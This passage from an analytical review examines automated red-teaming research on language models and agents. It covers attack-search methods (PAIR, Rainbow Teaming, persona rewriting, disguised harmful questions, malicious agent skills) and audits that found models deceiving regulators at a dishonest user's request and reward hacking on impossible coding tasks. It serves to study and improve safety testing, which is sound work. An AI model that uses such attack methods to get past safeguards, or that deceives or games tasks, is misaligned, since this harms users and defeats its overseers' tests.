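Tava's best explanation for the narrowing is that the reward counts only success. From the first round on, successful attacks were more alike than attacks overall, and new attacks that resembled earlier successes succeeded 10 to 14 percentage points more often than others. Training on success therefore kept favoring similar attacks. This explanation is plausible but not proven, since Tava ran each version once and never changed the reward.

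The result weakens the case for blaming seeds whenever a search is repetitive, as Diao and colleagues do. An attacker given no example attacks can treat its own first successes much like seeds and stay close to them.

### Rewarding variety

One remedy is to reward the attacker for variety as well as success. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists several earlier systems that do this, including one that rewards attacks for differing from past attempts. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on an attacker meant to work for any goal a person can describe.

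Each goal started as a short description, which a large model expanded into specific examples and ways to disguise the request. Software combined these into 36,220 prompts for training a much smaller attacker model. The best attacker trained without a reward for variety succeeded in 85% of tests on goals it had trained on, up from 34% before training. On new goals, such as getting the target to write code that relies on nonexistent software packages, its success rate rose only from 21% to 29%. Its successful attacks were also slightly less varied than before training.

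Longer training on the same goals seems to have contributed to this gap. Three passes through the training prompts gave the best results on familiar goals, but success on some of the new goals peaked earlier. Padmakumar and colleagues suspect that the attacker had begun to overfit, learning tactics that worked only on its training goals.

They then added a reward for writing attacks unlike those that the untrained model had written for the same prompts. The results were mixed:

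- In one setup, with one pass through the training prompts, the attacker succeeded slightly less often on familiar goals but more often on new ones. Its successful attacks were also more varied than the untrained model's.
- In the setup that had worked best without the extra reward, with three passes and a different target and judge, training collapsed. The attacker then rarely succeeded even on the goals it had trained on.

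The gain on new goals is encouraging, because a developer most needs an attacker that can find unfamiliar problems. But both results come from single runs, and the setups differed in too many ways to tell what caused the collapse. Padmakumar and colleagues weighted variety and success equally and lacked the resources to try other weightings, so a smaller reward for variety might have prevented the collapse.

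An attacker could also exploit their reward by repeating one new kind of attack, because the reward compares each new attack only with a fixed set of old ones. The attacks in the successful run were more varied, which suggests that this didn't happen there.

*PIPETTE* (2026) found that the attackers it studied could earn rewards for variety by rewording a few strategies, while their coverage of unfamiliar attacks stopped growing. It therefore keeps a running record of strategies and rewards the attacker for using ones not yet in it. In Tava's runs, the attacks became much more alike in meaning while a measure based on three-word phrases hardly changed, so a team that tracked only wording would have missed this loss of variety. For the invoice agent, it would be better to reward failures that need a new fix, however the test is worded.

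Padmakumar and colleagues also show how a seed can fail to test its intended hazard. For some of the new goals, neither the trained nor the untrained attacker ever succeeded. The model that expanded the descriptions had changed or dropped details that the judge was checking for, so the attacker was pursuing a slightly different goal.

### Rare failures and all-or-nothing judges

Seeds are most valuable when failures are rare and the judge gives near misses the same score as safe runs. For example, a judge that counts payments in a ledger gives the same score to an agent that nearly paid twice and to one that was never at risk of doing so. The score cannot guide the search until it finds its first double payment.

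If an attacker runs tests in groups of 16 and each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the failure, only 0.16% of groups will contain a success, and the attacker will learn nothing from the rest. If a good seed raises each test's chance to 1 in 50, about 28% of groups will contain a success.

Partial credit reduces the need for seeds. T-MAP's judge separates refusals, errors, partial successes and full successes, so the search can improve a test before it fully succeeds. PAIR's attacker receives the target's response as well as the score, so it can detect when a refusal has become less firm. For the invoice agent, the judge could give partial credit when the agent retries a payment without waiting. This would help the search find double payments, but would also steer it towards retries and away from double payments with other causes, such as a reminder that looks like a new invoice.

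Searching close to a seed is useful, but it can also make the search miss other failures. A search that varies the length of the delay, the amount and the supplier's name will test late payments thoroughly, but it is unlikely to find the failure where a mailbox tool returns only the first 50 messages. If that failure has no seed of its own, each test near the other seeds leaves one fewer to look for it.

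### Dividing tests between seeds and unguided search

A constructed example shows the size of this trade-off. Suppose an unguided test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing a particular failure, and a test near the right seed has a 1 in 50 chance. A team spreads 70% of its tests evenly over *k* seeds and leaves 30% unguided. If one seed is near the failure, the chance that any given test exposes it is

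$$p=\frac{0.7}{k}\times\frac{1}{50}+0.3\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

and the search needs 1/*p* tests on average. If no seed is near the failure, only the last term remains.

| Search | Average number of tests to find the failure | Chance of finding it within 5,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided only | 10,000 | 39% |
| 10 seeds, one near the failure | about 700 | 99.9% |
| 100 seeds, one near the failure | about 5,900 | 57% |
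| No seed near the failure | about 33,000 | 14% |

Adding seeds makes it more likely that one of them is near the failure, but it also leaves fewer tests for each. With 200 seeds, a seeded test is no more likely to find the failure than an unguided one, because only one test in 200 goes to the right seed. Duplicate seeds make this worse, because a hazard with several seeds gets several shares of the tests.

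A search can save tests by dropping seeds that produce nothing, but it has to run many tests on a seed before dropping it. Even with a productive seed, there is a 13% chance that 100 tests in a row will find nothing.

Whether the seeds help also depends on how many failures they are near. Suppose the agent has 20 failures, each as hard to find as the one above, and the team has 10 seeds and 5,000 tests. Unguided search would find about eight of the failures on average. The divided search would find about 11 if each seed is near a different failure, but only between four and five if just two of the seeds are near a failure. The two approaches would find about the same number when about six of the ten seeds are near a failure.

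A team can't know this in advance, but it can limit the damage. Let *q* be the chance that an unguided test exposes a failure, so that unguided search alone takes 1/*q* tests on average. If a share *u* of the tests is unguided, the chance that any given test exposes the failure is at least *uq*, however useless the seeds are. Therefore

$$\text{average number of tests}\le\frac{1}{uq}=\frac{1}{u}\times\frac{1}{q}$$

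If a share *u* of the search is reserved for unguided search, the expected wait for a failure that the seeds missed is at most 1/*u* times as long as it would be with unguided search alone. That limit is twice as long with 50% reserved, about 3.3 times with 30%, and ten times with 10%. With nothing reserved, there is no limit, and the search may never find the failure.

By the same reasoning, a search that put every test near the ten seeds would find a failure near one of them in 500 tests on average, compared with about 700 when 30% of tests are unguided. The 200 extra tests are worth running because unguided tests can find failures that nobody on the hazard team thought of.

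The limit also holds for an unguided search that learns as it goes, as long as it learns only from its own tests. If seeded and unguided tests share a Rainbow Teaming archive, a successful seeded test can become the parent of supposedly unguided ones, which then become more like the seeds. The unguided tests therefore need their own archive and instructions that leave out the seeds. If the team trains its attacker by reinforcement learning, the unguided tests also need a separate attacker that has never trained on the seeds.

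## Experiments that change the seeds or instructions and keep the search fixed

Seeds take up some of the tests, and whether they are worth it depends on how close they are to real failures, which a team can't know in advance. A team can still compare one kind of seed with another, but a fair experiment has to change the seeds or instructions and keep the target, the attacker model, the search algorithm and the number of tests the same. Few researchers have done this. Feffer and colleagues point out that papers on automated red-teaming nearly always compare algorithms without varying the instructions.

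### Forty-five versions of an instruction

Feffer and colleagues did the opposite, in the largest experiment of this kind. They took five instructions that organisations had written for human red-teamers: Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each one for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, their bodies and their minds) at three levels of specificity, which made 45 instructions. Each instruction then went through the same steps:

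1. The attacker model reads the instruction and writes 100 attacks.
2. PAIR, the algorithm that revises one prompt at a time, refines each attack against the target.
3. A judge model scores the response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counts as a success.

The five targets brought the total to 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results. The targets were open-weight models from Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai. They had no tools, so the experiment tested only the text they wrote, not actions an agent might take.

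The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Instruction | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low specificity | 19.2% | 14.6% | 20.7% | 18.3% |
| Medium specificity | 18.9% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| High specificity | 15.3% | 12.5% | 22.7% | 17.3% |
| With examples | 25.3% | 18.4% | 20.7% | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 12.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.8% | 13.8% | 15.5% | 15.1% |
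| Without definitions | 19.2% | 13.3% | 22.6% | 18.7% |
| Short | 16.9% | 10.9% | 24.3% | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 15.9% | 13.3% | 15.1% | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.9% | 15.7% | 23.2% | 19.2% |

Only psychological harm shows the pattern in the last column, where vague and very specific instructions both did better than those in between. For the other two kinds of harm, success fell at each step towards a more specific instruction. Results also differed between targets. For physical harm, the success rate against GLM-5.2, the largest target, was 13.9% at low specificity, 5.1% at medium and 5.3% at high.

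Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm makes a well-guarded model refuse, while a vague instruction leads to attacks that get past its defences. For autonomy, they suggest that a narrow instruction leaves the attacker with fewer productive ideas. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them.

A simpler possibility is that a vague instruction lets the attacker choose its own objectives, some of which will be easy. A search for any physical harm can therefore succeed more often than a search for one particular physical harm, even if it is no better at finding that particular harm.

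The evidence on specificity is fairly good in one respect, because Feffer's team set the level itself and rewrote every template at every level. But each level covers only one subject per kind of harm. For autonomy, the vague instruction covers anything that limits people's control over their decisions or work, the medium one covers misuse of intellectual property, and the most specific one adds the example of copying a long passage from a particular novel. The fall from 18.9% to 15.3% could easily have more to do with that novel than with specificity. Testing several subjects at each level would have helped separate the effect of subject from that of specificity.

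These instructions became more specific about the outcome, for example by going from physical harm to loss of life. A row in a hazard table is instead specific about how the outcome comes about. In the row for the late payment, for example, the bank makes the payment after the agent has stopped waiting. So the lower success of specific instructions for autonomy and physical harm is only weak evidence against seeds from a hazard study.

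### Five templates and 20,812 attacks

The results for examples look more useful to someone writing seeds. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't, and the gap was large for two of the three kinds of harm. Definitions of harm seemed to lower the success rate. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition sets a boundary and may make a model refuse.

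Nobody added examples to an instruction or removed them. The examples and definitions came with the original templates, and there were only five templates.

| Template | Words | Examples | Definitions of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 169 | Yes | No |
| Meta | 138 | No | Yes |
| KAIST | 73 | No | No |
| Gray Swan | 159 | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | 373 | Yes | Yes |

The "with and without examples" comparison sets two templates against the other three. The "with and without definitions" comparison splits the same five differently, but the UK template is in the "with" group both times. If each template contributed about the same number of attacks, the difference between 21.7% and 15.1% implies that Anthropic's template did about 13 percentage points better than Meta's.

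Those two templates differ in many ways besides examples and definitions. Anthropic's encourages the red-teamer to be creative and ask open questions. Meta's is about offensive language, tells people to avoid openly offensive wording and limits each message to 30 words. If that limit remained after the rewriting, it could have weakened the attacks even if the definitions had no effect.

Gray Swan's template has a different problem, because it was meant for security professionals testing computer systems. Even after the rewriting, some of its wording suited a network better than a chatbot. In one case shown in the paper, the resulting attack was a fairly ordinary request for the target to look for security risks in exposed code. A template like this could lower the average for instructions without examples even if examples made no difference.

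Instruction length was the strongest predictor of success in the statistical analysis, but three of the five templates were of medium length to begin with, so the results for medium-length instructions probably depend heavily on those three.

Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on length, examples and definitions is observational. They tried to allow for differences between templates with a model of this form:

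$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\text{effects of the four properties}+u_{\text{template}}+u_{\text{harm}}+u_{\text{target}}$$

Here *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds. The four properties are specificity, length, examples and definitions, and each *u* lets a template, kind of harm or target have its own success rate. This is a sensible way to analyse the data, but it can't make up for having only five templates. When every instruction with examples but no definitions comes from Anthropic's template, the data give little basis for separating the effect of the examples from that of the template's other features.

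### A frontier model as target and attacker

The main experiment used a fairly small attacker, so Feffer and colleagues repeated parts of it with a leading company's model, which they don't name. They report that the main findings held up, but the details are more mixed.

First, they used the frontier model as a sixth target. Attacks succeeded less often against it, and all four properties remained statistically significant when they analysed the six targets together. That isn't very surprising, since five-sixths of the data came from the original experiment. When they analysed the 4,153 attacks on the frontier target alone, length was no longer significant, but specificity, examples and definitions still were, though the first two only barely.

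Then they had a version of the frontier model rewrite the instructions and write the attacks. It produced 15,807 usable attacks on three of the original targets and the frontier target, and was more successful than the smaller attacker. Specificity and length again made a clear difference. The effects of examples and definitions were not significant in the main test (*p* = 0.083 and 0.182), but became significant when they removed the template term from the statistical model.

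The paper justifies removing the template term by saying that it overlaps with the other two. The terms do overlap, but removing one doesn't solve that problem. Without it, the model counts thousands of attacks as separate evidence about examples, even though they all come from five templates. The replication is decent evidence that specificity and length matter with a stronger attacker. For examples and definitions, it mostly confirms that five templates are too few to measure their effects.

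How much the instructions matter also depends on whether the frontier model is included. With the original five targets, a typical change of target multiplied the odds of success by about 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied them by 1.24. An attack with a 17% chance of success would rise to about 21% with the first change or 20% with the second. Feffer and colleagues conclude from this and related figures that the choice of instructions matters nearly as much as the choice of target.

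With the frontier model included among the targets, a typical change of target multiplied or divided the odds by about 5.7, which could lower the same 17% to below 4%. So the claim holds among five fairly similar models but fails when one target is much harder to attack. Instructions still matter in practice, because a developer usually has one model to test and can't swap it for an easier one, but can rewrite the instructions with almost no effort.

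The experiment didn't measure coverage. An instruction with examples might have a higher success rate because the attacker wrote a hundred versions of the example, just as people stay close to the examples they see. Feffer's team could have checked this by sorting the successful attacks by kind of failure. Until someone does, the success rates are a reason to try examples in seeds, but not to expect that they will widen the search.

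### Seeds built from an agent's code

In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the seeds and counted separate flaws. They studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that a user can install to teach an agent a new task. Someone can publish a harmful skill, so an agent needs to check what a skill tells it to do. They built a tool called TrustProbe to find places where agents don't check enough.

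TrustProbe first analyses an agent's source code to list the routes by which a skill's contents could reach a sensitive operation, such as changing a file. It listed 1,566 routes across 11 open-source agents. A language model then wrote one seed for each route. Each seed was a skill with a plausible task that should exercise that part of the agent. An automated search ran the seeds and revised the ones that fell short.

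The search found 104 flaws. The initial seeds exposed 75 of them, and mutation added the other 29.

To find out how much the code analysis contributed, Wang and colleagues replaced the seeds with generic ones that contained no information about the routes, and kept the mutation, scheduling and budget the same. This version found 46 flaws, 44.2% as many as the full system. That was 58 fewer, twice the number that mutation had added in the full system. In this experiment, mutation couldn't make up for the generic seeds within the budget.

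The results also depended on the search. When the researchers removed the score for how well a seed's task matched the targeted part of the agent, mutation found about 11 flaws instead of 29. When they chose seeds at random instead of using feedback, it found nine.

This is the best evidence here that well-informed seeds help an automated search find more kinds of failure, since each of the 104 flaws is on a different route. But the scoring favours the informed seeds. A flaw counted only if it was on a route that the code analysis had listed, so a flaw that a generic seed exposed elsewhere would not have counted. Wang and colleagues also give one figure for each version, without a range, although agents can behave differently from run to run. The gap between 46 and 104 is probably too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

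Software found the routes and a language model wrote the seeds, so the result also doesn't show that people should write them. The seeds helped because they drew on knowledge of how the system's parts connect. HAZOP teams use the same kind of knowledge when they divide a design into nodes and examine them one by one. TrustProbe has no equivalent of the guide words because the kind of failure it looks for is fixed in advance, namely content from a skill reaching an operation that it shouldn't control.

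Going through every route is wasteful if each seed is expensive, because only about one initial seed in 21 exposed a flaw. This was practical for TrustProbe because its own use of the language model cost $2.19 for the whole campaign, excluding the cost of running the agents. A team of engineers who wrote 1,566 seeds by hand would want a much higher yield.

Code analysis also can't find hazards that aren't in the code. It could discover that the invoice agent has a payment tool and that an invoice's contents can influence the tool, but not that the bank sometimes makes a payment four minutes after the call has timed out, because that depends on the bank. Someone who has worked in a payments department could still add hazards of this kind.

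### Expert and ordinary-user personas

Two papers from researchers at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University test whether giving an automated search someone's point of view helps. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and the later *PersonaTeaming* tested it on more models and added a study with people.

Both papers start from RainbowPlus, a successor to Rainbow Teaming, the method that keeps the best test of each kind. The seeds are up to 150 harmful requests from a public collection and are the same in every condition. The experiments change only the instructions for varying the seeds, by adding a persona for the model to adopt when it rewrites one.

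The researchers wrote four personas by hand: two experts (a political strategist and a historian who favors revisionism) and two ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor). In other conditions, a language model generated a new persona and kept it if it suited the seed at least as well as the current persona.

The 2025 paper ran 2,000 attacks per condition against GPT-4o, and the 2026 paper averaged results over six models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Diversity here is one minus a measure of how many words the attacks share, so a higher number means more varied wording.

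| Persona | Success, 2025 | Diversity, 2025 | Success, 2026 | Diversity, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (RainbowPlus) | 11% | 0.61 | 15.3% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 | about 21% | 0.55 |
| Revisionist historian | 28% | 0.51 | 25.7% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 | 14.3% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 | 13.3% | 0.63 |
| Generated experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22.3% | 0.63 |
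| Generated ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 | 16.0% | 0.67 |

Attacks using expert personas succeeded more often in both papers. The two handwritten experts made the wording more repetitive, presumably because every attack had to sound like the same person, but generating new experts avoided this. The generated ordinary users produced the most varied wording and only slightly more successes than RainbowPlus alone.

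Results for the handwritten ordinary-user personas are harder to interpret. These personas did slightly better than RainbowPlus in the 2025 paper and slightly worse in the 2026 paper. The mother's attacks were more varied than the yoga instructor's in 2025 but less varied in 2026. The 2026 paper describes ordinary-user personas as producing more diverse prompts, but the mother's score was below the baseline. A single persona is a poor basis for conclusions about ordinary users in general.

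No experts took part in these experiments, so the results aren't evidence that experts write better seeds. The researchers or GPT-4o made up all the personas, and GPT-4o also wrote the attacks and judged them. A persona can change which parts of its knowledge the model uses, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. For example, telling the model to be a banker won't give it a particular bank's rules for late payments if it doesn't already know them.

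The two kinds of persona differ in more than expertise. The political strategist's description includes a talent for manipulating people and a motive for doing so, while the mother's focuses on details such as her age, city and religion. *PersonaTeaming* suggests that motives raise the success rate and everyday details raise diversity. The results fit that explanation, but testing it would require giving the mother a motive or removing the strategist's.

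Expertise may explain little of the gain from even the best persona. The revisionist historian persona tended to move a request into an earlier era, which RainbowPlus can already do with its "historical scenario" attack style, so some of the gain may come from using one effective style more often.

Deng and colleagues also tried the generated personas without RainbowPlus's lists of risks and attack styles. The success rate fell from 23% to 16% for expert personas and from 15% to 8% for ordinary-user personas, and the 8% is below the 11% for RainbowPlus alone. So the personas were most useful when added to a systematic list. This is mildly encouraging for hazard methods, which also combine a fixed list with their users' knowledge, although RainbowPlus's lists cover attacks rather than deviations.

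None of these metrics measures coverage. The diversity score compares individual words, so it would rise if a search found new wordings of the same failure.

In the study with people, the 11 practitioners spent the last half hour using personas they had written themselves, and they were enthusiastic. All of them were surprised by some of the attacks the software produced from these personas and said they wouldn't have thought of those directions. One pointed out that most of the attacks still sounded like outsiders describing a group.

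Ten of the 11 participants wrote a persona based on themselves, usually with hobbies and background. They tended to give invented people skills and expertise instead. Some held back when they wrote as themselves. One participant said that writing "I" felt too close and that a third-person persona felt more like an experiment. A company that asks its staff for seeds might get bolder ones by asking what some other employee could do with the agent.

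Participants who did more editing of the software's attacks had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), and those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). The researchers take this as a sign that refining attacks is more productive than writing more personas. With 11 participants, that is a hypothesis at best. The researchers say they reported only the robust relationship and left out most comparisons as underpowered. Selecting results this way tends to exaggerate them. Skill could also explain the link between editing and success, since people who are better at red-teaming might spend more time editing.

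The practitioners' own suggestions may be more useful. Three of them wanted the tool to include unusual cases from incidents their teams had already collected, which would base the seeds on real failures instead of invented people.

### The missing trial of hazard-derived seeds

None of these experiments used seeds from a hazard study. Searches of research preprints up to December 2026 found no trial that gave an automated search seeds from HAZOP, STPA or FMEA and compared the results with those of an unguided search of an AI agent. Such a trial may exist elsewhere, perhaps inside a company, but for now there is no direct evidence on whether these methods improve automated red-teaming of agents.

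*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) covers a similar subject and includes HAZOP and FMEA in a long list of strategies for making systems built on language models safer. It is useful as a list of options, but it does not test either method.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) compares scenarios chosen by AI agents with randomly chosen ones in a simulated task, where a run fails if it takes too long or ends on the wrong tile. The agents' scenarios caused more failures. The typical run scored better than with random scenarios, but more runs scored very badly, which is useful for finding rare failures. However, random selection is a weaker baseline than a search that learns from its results. Comparing AI-written scenarios with random ones also can't separate what a hazard analysis contributes from what the model would have written without it.

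Zhou and colleagues come closest in method, because they compared different ways for a model to write seeds for agents. Part of their own approach is to show the model its earlier tests and ask for something different. A test of guide words should include this simpler alternative, because guide words might only push people away from what they have already written.

A useful trial needs a control group that writes seeds without guide words. If HAZOP seeds were compared only with an unguided search, they might do better just because someone who understood the system had spent a day writing them.

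It also needs many groups, for the same reason that five templates were too few. Suppose that seeds from an ordinary team lead a search to 12 kinds of failure on average, that guide words would raise this to 15, and that teams vary around their average with a standard deviation of 4. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of teams for each method has to be about

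$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times4^2}{3^2}\approx28$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The calculation gives 56 teams in all. With only one team of each kind, a researcher who ran a million tests could learn precisely which of the two teams wrote better seeds, but would learn almost nothing about the effect of guide words.

This is a lot of work, but it is manageable. Individuals could replace teams, and a small system like the invoice agent has six nodes, so each person might need only a day. Most of the effort would go into finding 56 people who know enough about payments.

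| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | What the researchers measured | Did they measure coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feffer and colleagues | Kind of harm and specificity, with length, examples and definitions varying alongside the templates | Attacker, PAIR and judge within each run of the experiment | Attack success rate | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Seeds with or without information from code analysis | Mutation, scheduling and budget | Number of separate flaws | Partly, as a share of the 104 flaws that the full system found |
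| Deng and colleagues | Persona that rewrites the seeds | Seeds, target and RainbowPlus, except in two conditions without its lists | Attack success rate and variety of wording | No |
| *PersonaTeaming*, automated tests | Persona that rewrites the seeds | Seeds and the same six targets | Attack success rate and variety of wording | No |
| *PersonaTeaming*, practitioners | Kind of assistance, always in the same order | The 11 participants | Edits, personas, successes and opinions | No |
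| Zhou and colleagues | Steps that a model follows to write seeds | Agents' tools and risk categories | Variety of planned tool calls | No, because the total number of failures is unknown |

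## Search without human seeds, and hazard studies done by language models

Nobody has run a trial comparing seeds from teams with and without guide words. A developer might reasonably want to include a third group of seeds, written by a language model with no experts involved. Several automated searches already work without human-written seeds, and engineers have begun to use language models to carry out HAZOP studies.

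### Personas instead of seeds

Diao and colleagues built AutoRed to avoid seeds. It starts from personas, such as an engineer or a pharmacist, and turns them into tests in four steps:

1. An attacker model takes on a persona and writes a one-line question meant to draw out something harmful without openly asking for it.
2. The team tried 50,000 such questions on six small models. A judge marked each response safe or unsafe, and a question got one point for each model that failed.
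3. The team trained another model, the verifier, to predict this score from 0 to 6, so that later questions didn't have to go to all six models.
4. AutoRed writes questions in bulk, keeps those with a predicted score of 5 or 6, and has the attacker rewrite low-scoring ones.

The 820 questions with a score of 6 make up the "Hard" set. The table compares its attack success rate with those of three methods that start from seeds or templates, and of StrongREJECT, a set of mostly human-written questions. The rates are for larger models from 2024 that were not used in the selection.

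| Tests | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V2 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRed Hard | 81.8% | 43.5% | 83.8% | 83.1% |
| ReNeLLM | 74.9% | 9.7% | 81.3% | 69.3% |
| CodeChameleon | 11.5% | 3.5% | 87.0% | 22.3% |
| GPTFuzzer | 5.5% | 0.6% | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 1.3% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 1.9% |

Selection probably explains much of why AutoRed looks so strong here. In a separate run of 100,000 questions, only 373 had a predicted score of 5 or more. The best 0.4% of almost any large set of tests should do well, and Diao and colleagues describe no such selection for the human-written questions.

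The personas led to far more questions that worked on nearly all the models. Without them, only 26 of 100,000 questions reached a score of 5. But the personas also led to fewer questions that worked on at least one model, with 11.4% scoring at least one point, against 23.5% without personas. These scores are the verifier's predictions, though, and when it predicted a score above 3, it was right only 68% of the time.

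In a fairer comparison, reported in an appendix, Diao and colleagues took two existing attack algorithms, replaced their usual seeds with AutoRed's Hard questions and ran them on two older models. The success rate fell in all four cases, from 60.8% to 56.4% and from 97.7% to 97.6% with one algorithm, and from 86.5% to 73.3% and from 68.7% to 41.1% with the other. In the accompanying text, they claim a consistent improvement, which contradicts these figures. The success rate may have fallen because these algorithms disguise openly harmful requests, and AutoRed's questions are already disguised.

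AutoRed's tests also varied more in meaning than the other methods' tests, scoring 0.83 compared with 0.67 for ReNeLLM. But each test includes its persona, so two tests may count as different mainly because their personas differ, such as a nurse and a roofer.

AutoRed also depends on more human choices than "seed-free" suggests. Its instructions for rewriting a question include one good example and one bad one, much like the examples PAIR's attacker receives. People also chose the judge, which agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 200 tests. In one published example, a dog owner asks for home remedies for an infection, and the target suggests some and recommends seeing a vet, a response that only a very strict judge would count as a failure.

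### From a risk category to test cases

When the system in *AutoRedTeamer* starts from a risk category such as hate speech, one component breaks the risk into parts and generates settings where each could come up, such as news commentary or a workplace. A second component writes test cases, each with a description of the harm, the expected outcome if the target fails, and the input. A third picks attack methods from a library, using a record of what worked on similar cases.

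Another agent updates the library more quickly than hazard teams update their methods. It searches for recent research papers, writes code for the promising attacks and tests them. If an attack succeeds less than 30% of the time, the agent revises it before adding it to the library.

The paper's headline results don't test seed-free search, because the part of the system that writes test cases was switched off. The system instead used 240 ready-made requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. It succeeded on 82% of them against Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 67% for the next best method, and on 28% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where no other method got above 14%. Against GPT-4o it came second, with 69% compared with 76% for the best method.

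A second experiment did start with only the names of 314 risk categories from a published taxonomy. AutoRedTeamer's tests succeeded 90% of the time against Llama 3 8B, compared with 21% for AIR-Bench, a set of human-curated prompts for the same categories. However, AutoRedTeamer could revise a test after it failed, while AIR-Bench's prompts were fixed. A fair comparison of their starting points would have required applying the same revisions to AIR-Bench's prompts. A more useful result is that, in three randomly chosen categories, AutoRedTeamer's successful tests were about as varied in meaning as the human-curated ones.

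People still supplied the taxonomy, the judge's instructions and the first four attacks in the library. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the system succeeded on 75% of the HarmBench requests using only those four attacks, and on 78% using only the attacks it had added. The added attacks also drew on papers by human researchers.

A developer could use such a system to test the invoice agent by giving the system a category such as "payment errors". That category is already a vague description of a hazard, and somebody had to think of it.

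### Fifteen evolved seeds

AlphaPetri evolves seeds for use in Petri. It writes candidate seeds, screens them for realism, tries them in a short audit and then a full one, and uses the best as parents for the next generation. It gives extra credit to seeds that bring out rare behaviours.

In a 2025 pilot, its developers evolved 15 seeds about deception and tried them on Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model. Four of the 15 produced a deception score of at least 7 out of 10, compared with five of 15 seeds from Petri's original human-written set, a result the developers call parity.

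Fifteen seeds are far too few to show that. A standard way to get a 95% interval for a small sample is Wilson's formula, where *p̂* is the observed share, *n* is the number of seeds and *z* is 1.96:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

This gives about 11% to 52% for the evolved seeds and 15% to 58% for the human-written ones. A similar calculation for the difference puts the evolved seeds between 36 percentage points worse and 24 points better. If both kinds really work 30% of the time, a test would need about 330 seeds of each kind to have an 80% chance of showing that the evolved ones are less than 10 points worse.

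It is also doubtful whether the four hits were cases of *unprompted* deception *towards the user*, which is what the score was meant to measure. In one published seed, the user asks for paperwork that makes evidence of unfair lending look insignificant to regulators, so the user prompted the deception and the regulators were its victims. The judge's summary describes the target as going beyond the request, so some of the deception may have been unprompted, but most of it looks like obedience to a dishonest user. Such obedience is also a real failure, but it needs a different fix.

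The developers also ran 43 evolved seeds on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model that the search hadn't trained on, and reported one case of deception. In that case, too, the seed had asked the target to describe a security failure as a success.

*Audit tools of the trade*, a newer experiment, gives a better idea of what a model auditor lacks when it works alone. It used two 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, as Petri auditors looking for reward hacking in coding agents. When the auditors could read transcripts of the target working on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that nobody can complete honestly, scores rose for all four pairs of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. Most of the rise remained when the researchers removed the transcripts and left only the abstract of the ImpossibleBench paper.

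So the auditors could run a revealing audit, but mostly didn't until they had read a paragraph about how other people had set one up. This is decent evidence that a few sentences of human know-how can still help a strong model. But the evidence covers only one behaviour, with 20 audits for each combination, and the transcripts had no such effect when the researchers described reward hacking to the auditor differently.

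Giving the auditor a real codebase, which was meant to make audits more realistic, lowered the scores from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The researchers had suspected that a codebase might limit the auditor to one setting and leave it less room to invent. Giving a model a detailed hazard table could cause the same problem.

### Language models doing HAZOP

Several groups have asked language models to do the hazard study itself. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same prompt and the same diagram of pipes and instruments, then compared the resulting worksheets with one that experts had prepared.

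All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, yet only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid. Checking model-written hazards by comparing their wording with an expert list may therefore miss scenarios that don't make sense.

Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. At those rates, about 7 to 13 of them would be valid. The safeguards the models proposed were mostly procedures, such as telling someone to check a valve, and few were changes to the equipment.

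An invalid scenario does less damage as a seed than in a chemical plant's safety file, because testing it in a sandbox takes little effort. But it can still mislead developers. Suppose a model writes that the company's bank sometimes pays the wrong amount, when in fact it never does. Unless someone who knows the bank catches the error, the simulated bank will pay the wrong amount, the agent will fail to notice, and the developer will spend a week fixing a problem that can't occur.

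Other engineers have tried to improve the results with better prompts. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) studied a portable water-production system. They split the analysis into several prompts, added worked examples and had experts on the system review the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. They see the model as an aid in the early stages of a study, and still advise caution in places.

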